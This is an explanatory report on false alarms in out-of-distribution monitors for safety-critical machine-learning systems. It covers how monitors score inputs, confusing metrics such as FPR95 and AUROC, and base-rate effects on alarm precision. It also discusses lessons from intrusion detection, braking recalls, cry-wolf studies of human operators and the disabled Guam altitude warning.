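# False alarms in out-of-distribution monitors for safety-critical systems

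## What is an out-of-distribution monitor, and what counts as a false alarm?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks the inputs to a machine-learning model and raises an alarm when one looks unlike the model's training data. Engineers consider such monitors for systems in which a wrong output can hurt someone, such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and aircraft. A neural network learns its task from examples, without a full specification of what a pedestrian or a runway looks like, so its behaviour on an input far from those examples is hard to predict. The network's own confidence is a poor guide because it can be high even when the output is wrong (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*).

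In-distribution data comes from the same source and conditions as the training data, and the monitor should accept it. Strictly, a false alarm is an alarm on in-distribution data.

### From camera image to alarm

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft. It uses a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object-detection network, which they tuned on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The network returns a box around the runway in each new image, and other software can compute the aircraft's position from the runway's position in the image.

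Dario and colleagues placed an OOD monitor in front of this detector. It works as a pipeline of input, score, threshold, alarm and fallback. The input is a single camera image, from which the monitor computes four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They had already computed the same four numbers for every training image, fitted a smooth distribution to each number, and set thresholds to mark off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. If any of the four numbers for a new image lies beyond its threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and rejects the image before the detector processes it.

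Most monitors give each input a single score, which is higher for more unusual inputs, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor stricter, so it catches more unusual inputs but also flags more ordinary ones. Some monitors, including those in the *Monitizer* toolkit (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), use an equivalent reversed scale and raise an alarm when the score falls below the threshold.

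When the monitor raises an alarm, the system switches to a fallback, which is whatever it does instead of relying on the model. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitoring do not investigate this step. The common fallbacks are to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the network, to hand control to a person, or to brake. All of these have drawbacks. A handover is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. In the landing example, the crew might have to take over or break off the approach, even if the alarm was false.

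### How monitors compute the score

The simplest scores, such as brightness and edge counts, are statistics of the raw signal. They take little compute and require no access to the network. Ferreira and colleagues judge them good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at detecting subtler changes of content. For example, a vehicle parked on the runway would hardly alter the average brightness of the image.

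Reconstruction error is a score computed with an autoencoder, a network whose encoder *f* compresses an input *x* into a short code and whose decoder *g* rebuilds the input from that code. The score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version, ‖*x* − *g*(*f*(*x*))‖². An autoencoder trained only on ordinary data should rebuild ordinary inputs well and strange ones badly, but this is not guaranteed. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark of monitors for agents that learn by trial and error, that an expressive autoencoder sometimes rebuilds strange inputs with low error too.

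Other monitors look inside the model. On its way to an answer, a network turns an image into long lists of numbers, its internal features, and a monitor can measure how far the features of a new input lie from those of the training data. The usual yardstick is the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the average feature vector of the training data and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, then the squared distance of a point *x* is

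*d*²(*x*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

With a single feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, the formula also accounts for correlation. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 4 and 80, because the second point breaks a pattern that the training data almost always follows. The method depends on a good estimate of Σ and works best when the data forms a roughly elliptical cloud. When the estimate is unstable, Mittag and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it.

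The last family uses the model's output. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into positive numbers summing to one, and the monitor flags an input when the largest of these numbers is low. This takes very little extra computation, but it relies on the same overconfident outputs that made a monitor necessary. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, met this problem in another runway camera. Their network predicts a margin of error for each runway corner it locates. They could expect those margins to be right only on data for which the model generalises well, so they added a separate check of whether the predicted corners together fit the known shape of the runway.

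Much of the literature uses "OOD monitor" for all four families. Dario and colleagues would reserve the term for monitors that use only the input, since an odd value inside the network may result from either a strange image or the network processing a normal one incorrectly.

### Outcomes and rates

An input is either ordinary or unusual, and the monitor either raises an alarm or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The invented figures below are for a runway camera that takes 1,000 ordinary images and 200 in fog, a condition absent from the training data.

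| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image (1,000) | 50 false alarms | 950 correct acceptances |
| Foggy image (200) | 120 detections | 80 misses |

The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that trigger an alarm, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of inputs warranting an alarm that trigger one, here 120 out of 200, or 60%. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that are justified, here 120 out of 170, or about 71%.

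Of these three, only precision depends on the mix of inputs. If fog were ten times rarer, with 20 foggy images instead of 200, the same monitor at the same threshold would produce 12 justified alarms and 50 false ones, and precision would fall to 19%. The false alarm rate depends only on the ordinary data and the threshold, so engineers can measure it before deployment without knowing what strange inputs the monitor will encounter.

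### Three complaints that share a name

The table depends on agreement about which inputs deserve an alarm, but people use "false alarm" to mean at least three different things.

The clearest false alarm is one raised on an ordinary input. For example, a monitor might flag an image taken on a clear day, of a runway like those in the training set, perhaps because pale concrete pushes the brightness just above the monitor's threshold. Such an alarm isn't a sensible precaution, because the conditions haven't changed from those in training. The rest of this report is mainly about these alarms, and "false alarm rate" always refers to them.

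A monitor may also flag an image that really is unusual but that the model handles well. Suppose the fog is thin and the detector still puts its box in the right place. The monitor has worked as designed, yet the system has lost a correct output. An alarm on any input that the model would have handled correctly, ordinary or not, is an unneeded rejection. Dario and colleagues are counting unneeded rejections when they refer to "a significant rate of false alarms" in their runway experiment. False alarms and unneeded rejections overlap, but they are not the same. If the detector fails on an ordinary image and the monitor happens to flag it, the alarm is false by the definition above, even though it stopped a wrong output. Whether a monitor should look for unusual inputs rather than wrong outputs is a separate dispute.

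The remaining complaint is about drift, a lasting change in the data that a deployed model receives. A drift detector compares a batch or stream of recent inputs with reference data, whereas an OOD monitor judges inputs one at a time. Suppose an airline fits new cameras with slightly warmer colours. A drift detector may well report this real difference, but the runway detector may work as well as it did before. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) say that an alarm is due only if the distribution of inputs in use differs from that of the training inputs and the model also performs worse on the inputs in use. This is hard to check because the correct answers are often missing at the time. One of their test cases is a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, so the correct answer may not be known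 for two weeks. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) note that tests which compare only the inputs are sensitive to benign shifts because they don't use the correct answers.

The complaints are worth separating because fixing one may not fix another. For example, engineers can raise the threshold until the monitor flags only 1% of ordinary images, but the crew flying through thin, harmless fog may get as many alarms as before.

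### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

False alarm rates in the research literature are easy to misread because papers differ on which class they call "positive". In a yes-or-no test, the positive class is whatever the test looks for. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the test labels correctly, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it labels as positive. If OOD inputs are the positives, as smoke is for a smoke detector, then the FPR is the false alarm rate. But many papers on OOD detection call the in-distribution data positive, so their FPR is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor misses.

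At a fixed threshold, papers most often quote the "FPR at 95% TPR", or FPR95. In the foggy runway example, with ordinary images as positives, a TPR of 95% means that the monitor accepts 950 of the 1,000 ordinary images. The false alarm rate is therefore 5%, however good the monitor is. The FPR is the share of foggy images that the monitor accepts, which is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Reading that 40% as the false alarm rate would overstate it eightfold.

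If the foggy images are the positives instead, a TPR of 95% means catching 190 of the 200, so the engineers must lower the threshold. If 300 ordinary images then also set off the alarm, the FPR is 30%. This FPR is a false alarm rate, but only at the lower threshold. For the same monitor, then, the FPR95 is 40% when it measures missed foggy images and 30% when it measures false alarms.

Papers use both conventions. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD samples mistaken for ordinary ones, and in the same sentence wrongly describes it as indicating the model's "propensity for false alarms". *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual inputs in graph data, uses FPR95 for the rate at which a detector flags ordinary samples. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera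 and Moeslund (2023) found that a prominent benchmark and a well-known method paper, both from 2022, reported different quantities under that name. Some papers do not state which class they treat as positive. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) complain that studies cite one another while switching between the two versions without explanation, and they propose the subscripts FPR95_ID and FPR95_OOD to mark which class is positive.

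A reader who recognises the inverted figure can still use it. If the monitor misses 40% of foggy images when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones, it detects 60% of foggy images at a false alarm rate of 5%. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports this detection rate directly, with the false positive rate fixed at 5%. That is closer to what an operator needs, because the operator can first decide how many false alarms are tolerable and then see how many unusual inputs the monitor detects within that limit.

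### What AUROC leaves out

Most papers lead with a different number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Swapping which class counts as positive doesn't change the AUROC, provided the score is also reversed.

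AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one, so two monitors with the same AUROC can have very different false alarm rates. For example, monitor A might rank 90% of foggy images above every ordinary image and scatter the other 10% evenly among the ordinary ones. Monitor B might rank 90% of ordinary images below every foggy image and scatter the other 10% evenly among the foggy ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. To catch 95% of the foggy images, monitor A must flag half of all ordinary images, while monitor B must flag fewer than 10%. To catch 90%, monitor A doesn't have to flag any ordinary images, while monitor B must flag 9%.

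Real monitors can also have similar AUROCs but very different false alarm rates. Mittag and colleagues injected faults into a simulated lunar lander and tested eight monitors on each fault. The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.919 for a stuck actuator and 0.927 for altered dynamics, such as a change in how the lander responds to its controls. At a detection rate of 95%, the false alarm rate was 50.9% for the stuck actuator and 17.0% for altered dynamics.

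The choice of threshold can matter even more than the choice of monitor. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues examined ODIN, a monitor based on softmax confidence, on a network that sorts small photographs into ten kinds of object, with pictures of house numbers as the unusual inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs, ODIN missed 51% of the house numbers. When they instead tuned the threshold on a separate set of unfamiliar photographs, ODIN missed 17%, but its false alarm rate rose from 5% to nearly 20%. The AUROC was 89.9% in both cases, since neither the monitor nor the data had changed.

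An AUROC also applies only to the kind of unusual input used to measure it. In tests by Azeem and colleagues on a network that reads handwritten digits, one monitor had the highest AUROC of all on noisy images, 0.89, but an AUROC of 0 on images with inverted colours, meaning it ranked practically every inverted image as more normal than the ordinary ones. To estimate how many false alarms to expect, an operator needs two other numbers, the false alarm rate at the threshold in use and the number of ordinary inputs that arrive in an hour or a day.

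## How many false alarms make a monitor impractical?

Researchers often test monitors at a false alarm rate of 5%. Whether that rate is practical in a deployed system depends on how rare the hazards are, how often the monitor makes a decision, and what happens after each alarm.

### Precision when hazards are rare

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is hazardous, that all the others are in-distribution, and that the monitor detects 95% of the hazardous ones. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are hazardous and the monitor flags 950 of them. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 in-distribution inputs. Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are justified, so alarm precision is about 1.9%. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would raise 999 false alarms, and precision would be about 49%.

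Bayes' rule gives the general formula. It says that the probability of a hazard given an alarm equals the probability of a hazard and an alarm together, divided by the probability of an alarm. Let *p* be the share of inputs that are hazardous, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate. A hazard and an alarm occur together with probability *pD*, and a false alarm occurs with probability (1 − *p*)*F*. Therefore

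precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, use the same formula for events such as cardiac arrests in hospital. They point out that as *p* shrinks, precision falls towards zero unless *F* is extremely small. The table shows precision for a monitor with a 95% detection rate.

| Share of inputs that are hazardous | False alarm rate 5% | False alarm rate 0.1% | False alarm rate 0.001% |
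|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.9% | 49% |

Detecting more hazards barely improves precision. In the original example, catching every hazard would raise it only from 1.87% to 1.96%, because nearly all the alarms come from ordinary inputs. Engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1 in 9,500 for nine in ten alarms to be justified.

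### From rates to alarms per hour

A monitor that checks 10 camera images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If all the images are ordinary, a 5% false alarm rate produces 1,800 false alarms an hour. To average one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the monitor would need a rate of 1 in 36 million. Engineers would need thousands of hours of ordinary footage to verify that rate.

Flagged frames are not the same as interruptions, though. Consecutive frames look alike, so if glare pushes one frame over the threshold, it will probably push the next few over as well. If each burst lasts three seconds, the 1,800 flagged frames make up 60 episodes an hour. If the alarms instead fell on frames at random, they would make up about 1,700. Engineers need both counts. The number of frames shows how long the system goes without the model's output, here three minutes in every hour, and the number of episodes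 shows how often the fallback has to start. (Filters that wait for several flagged frames in a row can reduce the second number.)

False alarms can also be counted over a whole task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a paper on monitors for language models, counts a false alarm if the monitor flags a safe sequence at any step. A low rate per frame can still disrupt many tasks. A two-minute landing approach at 10 frames a second contains 1,200 frames. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, about 70% of ordinary approaches would include at least one false alarm if the frames were independent, but only around 4% would if the alarms came in bursts of 30. An operator therefore can't work out the number of disrupted landings from the rate per frame alone.

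### The argument in intrusion detection

Computer security faced this problem long before machine-learning monitors were common. Intrusion detection software searches system logs or network traffic for attacks, and one type, anomaly detection, flags whatever looks unusual, much as an OOD monitor does. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a hypothetical small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. It treats these as 100,000 events of 10 records each and assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting one event.

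Even a detector that caught both intrusions could raise only one false alarm a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 events, if two-thirds of its alarms were to be true. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, that share would fall to about 58%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and only around 2% of alarms would be true. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarm by then. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

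Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests and found that the anomaly detectors' false alarm rates were all at least ten times too high. Some other detectors, including ones that look for known attack signatures, came close to the target. His installation was hypothetical, and he acknowledged that using 10 records as the unit was a simplification. A different unit would change the required rate, just as counting frames and counting episodes give different results for a camera.

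Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisited the question using papers mostly from around 2017. He put most false alarm rates at around 1 in 100. Rare exceptions came near 1 in 1,000, which is still a hundred times Axelsson's target. His example was a campus network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or roughly 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.37% of packets, it would produce about 442,700 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so each shift would need 36,892 analysts. This is close to a worst case, since it treats every flagged packet as a separate alert. Erbacher notes that monitoring whole sessions is less demanding and that software could remove duplicates. But even a hundredfold reduction would leave enough alerts to require more than 360 analysts per shift.

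Later results on test data are no closer to the target. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of about 5.5% for a standard method and 2.0% for a new neural network. On a network with 50,000 traffic flows an hour, that would reduce false alerts from 2,750 to 1,000 an hour. The paper presents this as the difference between an overwhelmed team and one that can function. That seems optimistic, because 1,000 alerts an hour would still occupy more than 80 analysts if each handled 12 an hour. In *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a detector for internet-connected devices flagged 28.6% of harmless test records.

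Working security centres see very low precision, though only partly because of detector mistakes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million alerts from the security team of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The team of nine faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of the alerts were connected with a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the software correctly matched an event that proved innocent. A more accurate detector would still raise most of these, since they are closer to an OOD monitor's unneeded rejections than to its false alarms. Despite the volume of alerts, the network alerts missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

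### When low precision is tolerable

In *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring*, Plevris (2024) applies the same arithmetic to software that looks for damage in drone photographs of buildings. In his invented city, 1 building in 1,000 is damaged. The software detects 98% of damaged buildings and wrongly flags 5% of intact ones. Out of 100,000 buildings, it flags 5,093, of which 98 are damaged, so precision is 1.92%.

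Plevris concludes that such a result has practically no value to a decision maker. That is true for an owner about to start repairs because of a single alarm, but it seems too strong for the survey as a whole. A flagged building is about 19 times as likely to be damaged as an average one, and the city can find 98 of its 100 damaged buildings by sending engineers to about 5% of the total. That may be worthwhile if follow-up visits are cheap. The survey also runs only occasionally rather than ten times a second, and a second inspection doesn't harm an intact building. A precision of 2% would be much harder to accept if every alarm closed a bridge.

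### What a false alarm costs when no person checks it

In an automatic system, the fallback starts before anyone can judge whether the alarm was justified. If a false alarm interrupts a landing, for example, the aircraft has to climb away and try again, which is called a go-around. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reports that go-arounds normally happen on one to three of every 1,000 flights. It also cites a finding from a 2013 safety forum that one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits or running short of fuel. If a runway monitor forced a needless go-around on 1% of landings, it would add 10 go-arounds per 1,000 flights. If those were as risky as the ones in the reports, the monitor would cause a potentially hazardous go-around on one flight in 1,000. The true risk may be lower, since crews may be more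 likely to report an eventful go-around than a smooth one. An expert quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation also says that crews handle go-arounds better if they decide early than if they are forced into one at the last second.

There is better evidence on needless stops by road vehicles. Automatic emergency braking detects obstacles rather than unfamiliar inputs, but its false alarms have the same effect as those of an OOD monitor with braking as its fallback. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers an investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks that may brake with nothing in front of them. NHTSA reviewed 347 reports that might relate to the defect, including 24 involving a crash, 13 with an alleged injury and one with a fatality. The manufacturer said the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by five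 miles per hour. So most false alarms of this kind probably do little harm, though a few may be very harmful.

Even a harmless fallback takes away a function, which *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes as reduced availability of the perception system. If a monitor rejects 5% of ordinary runway images, the landing system gets no runway position from those images. The rejections may not matter if they are scattered through the approach, but they could matter a great deal if they all come just before touchdown.

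### Working out a tolerable rate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated in *RESCUE* how many false alarms a simulated robot arm could tolerate. A neural network controls the arm using camera images and written instructions, and a monitor tries to recognise attempts that will fail. After an alarm, the system stops, resets the scene and starts again. A false alarm here is one raised during an attempt that would have succeeded, so it is strictly an unneeded rejection.

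In one of their main tests, the arm failed in 13.7% of attempts, always by running out of time. The researchers assumed that a typical successful attempt is equivalent to a tenth of a reset. By their figures, stopping an attempt that would fail saves about 0.23 of a reset if it is stopped at the start, while interrupting a good one adds about 1.24 resets, because the system has to reset and repeat the task. Each false alarm therefore adds more than five times what a correct alarm can save, and there are about six good attempts for every bad one. As a result, even a detector that spotted every failure instantly would do more harm than good at a false alarm rate above roughly 3%.

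The limit is lower for real monitors because they miss some failures and detect others late. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for a while, caught 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. It was worth using only if its false alarm rate stayed below 1.01%. The researchers had set its threshold to give a rate of 5%, but the actual rate was 7.25%, so using the monitor was worse than letting every attempt run to the end.

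The result changed when failures were more common or the fallback carried a smaller penalty. With deliberately weakened controllers, a different monitor reduced the total penalty in three of six tests, with the largest reduction where 34% of attempts failed. When alarms led to a short recovery movement instead of a full reset, the extra penalty from the monitors fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but in the main tests none was clearly better than having no monitor. These results come from simulation with assumed penalties, and a failed attempt only wasted time. If failures could break the robot or injure someone, more false alarms would be worth tolerating.

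For these reasons, no single false alarm rate is acceptable everywhere. A rate of 5% could be fine for an occasional survey of buildings, but it is too high for this robot arm and far too high for a camera monitor that decides ten times a second whether to stop a car. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a review of intrusion detection studies, finds no basis for a universal limit or for assuming that a rate measured on a benchmark will hold in use. The acceptable rate also depends on which inputs the monitor rejects. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted runway images because such images are rare in practice, but the same rate on ordinary images would make the landing system useless.

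### Is one catch worth any number of false alarms?

Someone might object that in safety-critical work, false alarms should count for very little next to a miss, because a missed hazard could kill hundreds of people, whereas a false alarm is an inconvenience. But false alarms must count for something, because a monitor designed only to avoid misses would reject every input, and nobody would use the system.

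How little depends on the fallback. Let *H* be the average harm from a hazard that the fallback would prevent, and let *C* be the average harm from using the fallback once. Every alarm costs *C*, but only the justified ones prevent *H*. Acting on the alarms therefore reduces harm only if

precision × *H* > *C*.

At the first example's precision of 1.9%, the fallback must be less than 1/50 as harmful as the hazard. A second look at a building easily meets this condition, but sudden braking in traffic may not, particularly if the missed hazard would often have caused no accident.

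Hyundai recalled 421,078 cars in May 2026 because their crash-detection software was strict enough to create a safety risk. According to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, the camera software was "conservatively tuned" to detect imminent frontal crashes and could brake earlier than the driver expected. This increased the risk that a vehicle following closely would hit the car from behind. NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 376 reports, including four rear-end crashes and four alleged injuries. These reports show that false alarms should be counted as a safety risk and not only as an inconvenience. They don't show that the braking system did more harm than good, because there is no count of the crashes it prevented.

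Aviation gives the objection more support. Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* names failure to go around as the leading risk factor in approach and landing accidents, and reports that crews follow go-around policy in only about 3% of unstable approaches. More go-arounds in those cases could well save lives, even though the manoeuvre has risks. But an OOD monitor that misfires on ordinary images would mostly interrupt stable approaches, where there is much less danger to avoid, so the risk of a go-around is harder to justify.

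## How do people respond to a monitor that is often wrong?

The comparison of *H* and *C* assumes that every alarm triggers the fallback. If the fallback is a person, it also matters whether that person still acts on alarms after many false ones. Research on warnings distinguishes compliance from reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to perform the action that an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert. A pilot complies with a runway monitor by breaking off the landing when it sounds, and relies on it by not double-checking the runway position while it is quiet.

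In theory, a sensible user would comply with alarms if most of them are right, which is what alarm precision measures, and would rely on the monitor if most of its silences are right. In the earlier example of the foggy runway, 71% of alarms are justified and 92% of silences are correct. If the number of false alarms doubled from 50 to 100, precision would fall to 55%, but 92% of silences would still be correct. The crew would have more reason to doubt alarms but no new reason to doubt silences. A crew that learns of misses should watch the runway more closely when the monitor is silent, but it needn't be slower to act on alarms.

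The gap is widest when hazards are rare. In the earlier example with 1 hazard in 1,000 inputs, only 1.9% of alarms are justified, but more than 99.99% of the inputs that raise no alarm are safe.

### An experiment on false alarms and misses

People may not keep the two responses so separate. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge and pressing a key if its value left a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, since students had to add two scales and compare the total with a range that changed every 30 seconds.

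The gauge went out of range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group of students had no aid. The other three groups each had an aid, a synthetic voice meant to announce each failure. The perfect aid announced all 40 failures and nothing else. The false-alarm aid also announced all 40, but it gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but announced only 8 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

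| Aid | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Response time, all trials | Response time after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| False-alarm | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Miss-prone | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the students told failures from normal readings, with 0 meaning pure guesswork.

The miss-prone aid had the effect the theory predicts. Its users kept checking the gauge, and when the aid wrongly stayed silent, they followed it only 5% of the time. When it gave a spoken alert, they responded as fast as users of the perfect aid.

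The false-alarm aid hurt performance more. After a correct alarm, its users took about four times as long to respond as users of the perfect aid, and they were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. The delay suggests that they were checking the gauge before pressing the key, yet they still acted on 35% of the false alarms. Their joystick control was also worse than the perfect-aid group's, even in trials when the voice stayed silent. They had no reason to check the gauge in those trials, since their aid never missed a failure. So false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance.

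Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and may come to see the aid as faulty in general. The many interruptions may also have disrupted the joystick task. The students' slower responses count against another explanation the researchers considered, that students were looking at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, because this should have made them faster.

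The groups had only eight students each, and the conditions were extreme, with a false alarm rate of 80% and failures in half of all trials. The effect on reliance also varies between experiments, whereas the loss of compliance is more consistent. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that more false alerts made pilots less compliant but improved their performance on a second task. One possible reason is that an alarm with a low threshold misses fewer events, so pilots can safely give it less attention while it is silent.

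### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

Psychologists call this loss of response the cry-wolf effect. In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers of an electric shock, called it off, and then warned them again. Signs of fear, such as a raised heart rate, were weaker after the second warning. This is evidence about how frightened people feel, not about how they act on a warning.

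In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, so if half the alarms were true, they responded to about half. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true. If 75% are true, a person who responds to a random 75% of alarms is right in 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of cases, while a person who responds to every alarm is right in 75%. Matching also misses more real hazards as precision falls. At a precision of 1.9%, a person would respond to about 1 alarm in 50 and ignore 98% of the real hazards the monitor caught. This is an extrapolation, and people who can check an alarm before deciding should do better.

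Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined results from 20 studies and estimated that an automated aid must be about 70% reliable to help. Below that, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. Consistent with this estimate, Bartlett and McCarley later found, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved people's performance, while an aid with 60% reliability did not. People generally used the aids less than they should have, but this was less of a mistake with the poorer ones.

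The 70% threshold is easy to misapply to an OOD monitor. Reliability here is the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including when it correctly gives no alarm. The monitor with a precision of 1.9% is correct on 95% of inputs, well above the 70% threshold, even though nearly all its alarms are false. Reliability also doesn't distinguish between types of error. Both imperfect aids in the student experiment had a reliability of 60%, but only the false-alarm aid left users clearly worse at spotting failures than no aid did.

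### Controllers who kept responding

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. Radar systems there issue a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. If false alerts lead controllers to neglect alerts, they should respond worst at the facilities where false alerts are most common. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for this pattern in radar recordings of 497 alerts from five facilities (*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, 2009). For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether and how soon an aircraft changed its path, and whether the two aircraft ended up closer than the rules allow.

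Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But facilities with more false alerts didn't have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

That last finding probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory. Controllers watch the traffic all the time, so they can judge an alert at a glance and have often dealt with the problem already. The students had to leave the joystick task and do mental arithmetic to check an alarm. Many false conflict alerts are probably also easy to understand. For example, two aircraft may really be converging, but the software may have no data on a turn that one of them is about to make. Such an alert is unnecessary, but it doesn't make the system look broken. Controllers also have more training than students and far more to lose from ignoring a true alert.

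The study has limits too. Five facilities is a small sample for detecting a trend. If a controller had already turned an aircraft before the alert, the recording can't show whether they would have heeded it. Slightly more than half of these alerts were true, a far higher precision than a monitor for rare hazards is likely to achieve.

Some conflict alerts are much less precise. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 alerts over 11 months in the upper airspace of a West African region. Expert reviewers judged 313 of them false. Controllers could come to disregard such alerts, according to the study. The American finding is little reassurance here because it comes from facilities where a typical alert had about an even chance of being true.

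### Guam: switching the warning off

The organisation that runs a warning system can also respond to false alarms, by changing the system's settings or turning it off. This happened at Guam, a US island in the Pacific. In the early hours of 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, was approaching the airport in rain when it flew into a hill about three miles from the runway. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000).

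The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had a minimum safe altitude warning system at Guam. Such a system alerts a controller by sight and sound when an aircraft is too low or about to be, so the controller can have the pilots warned. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings at US centres for en-route traffic were unnecessary, compared with 62% of conflict alerts. They based this partly on how often controllers responded, so the estimate can't show whether every ignored warning was harmless.

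At Guam, staff dealt with the nuisance alerts by restricting the system to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, which left it inactive in almost all of the island's airspace. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff prepared the new settings in March 1993 and reportedly meant to use them only until someone found a better solution. The settings took effect in February 1995 and were still in use at the time of the crash two and a half years later. Evaluators noted in July 1995 that the system was inhibited, but new software in April 1996 kept the same ring. Evaluators did not mention the problem in April 1997.

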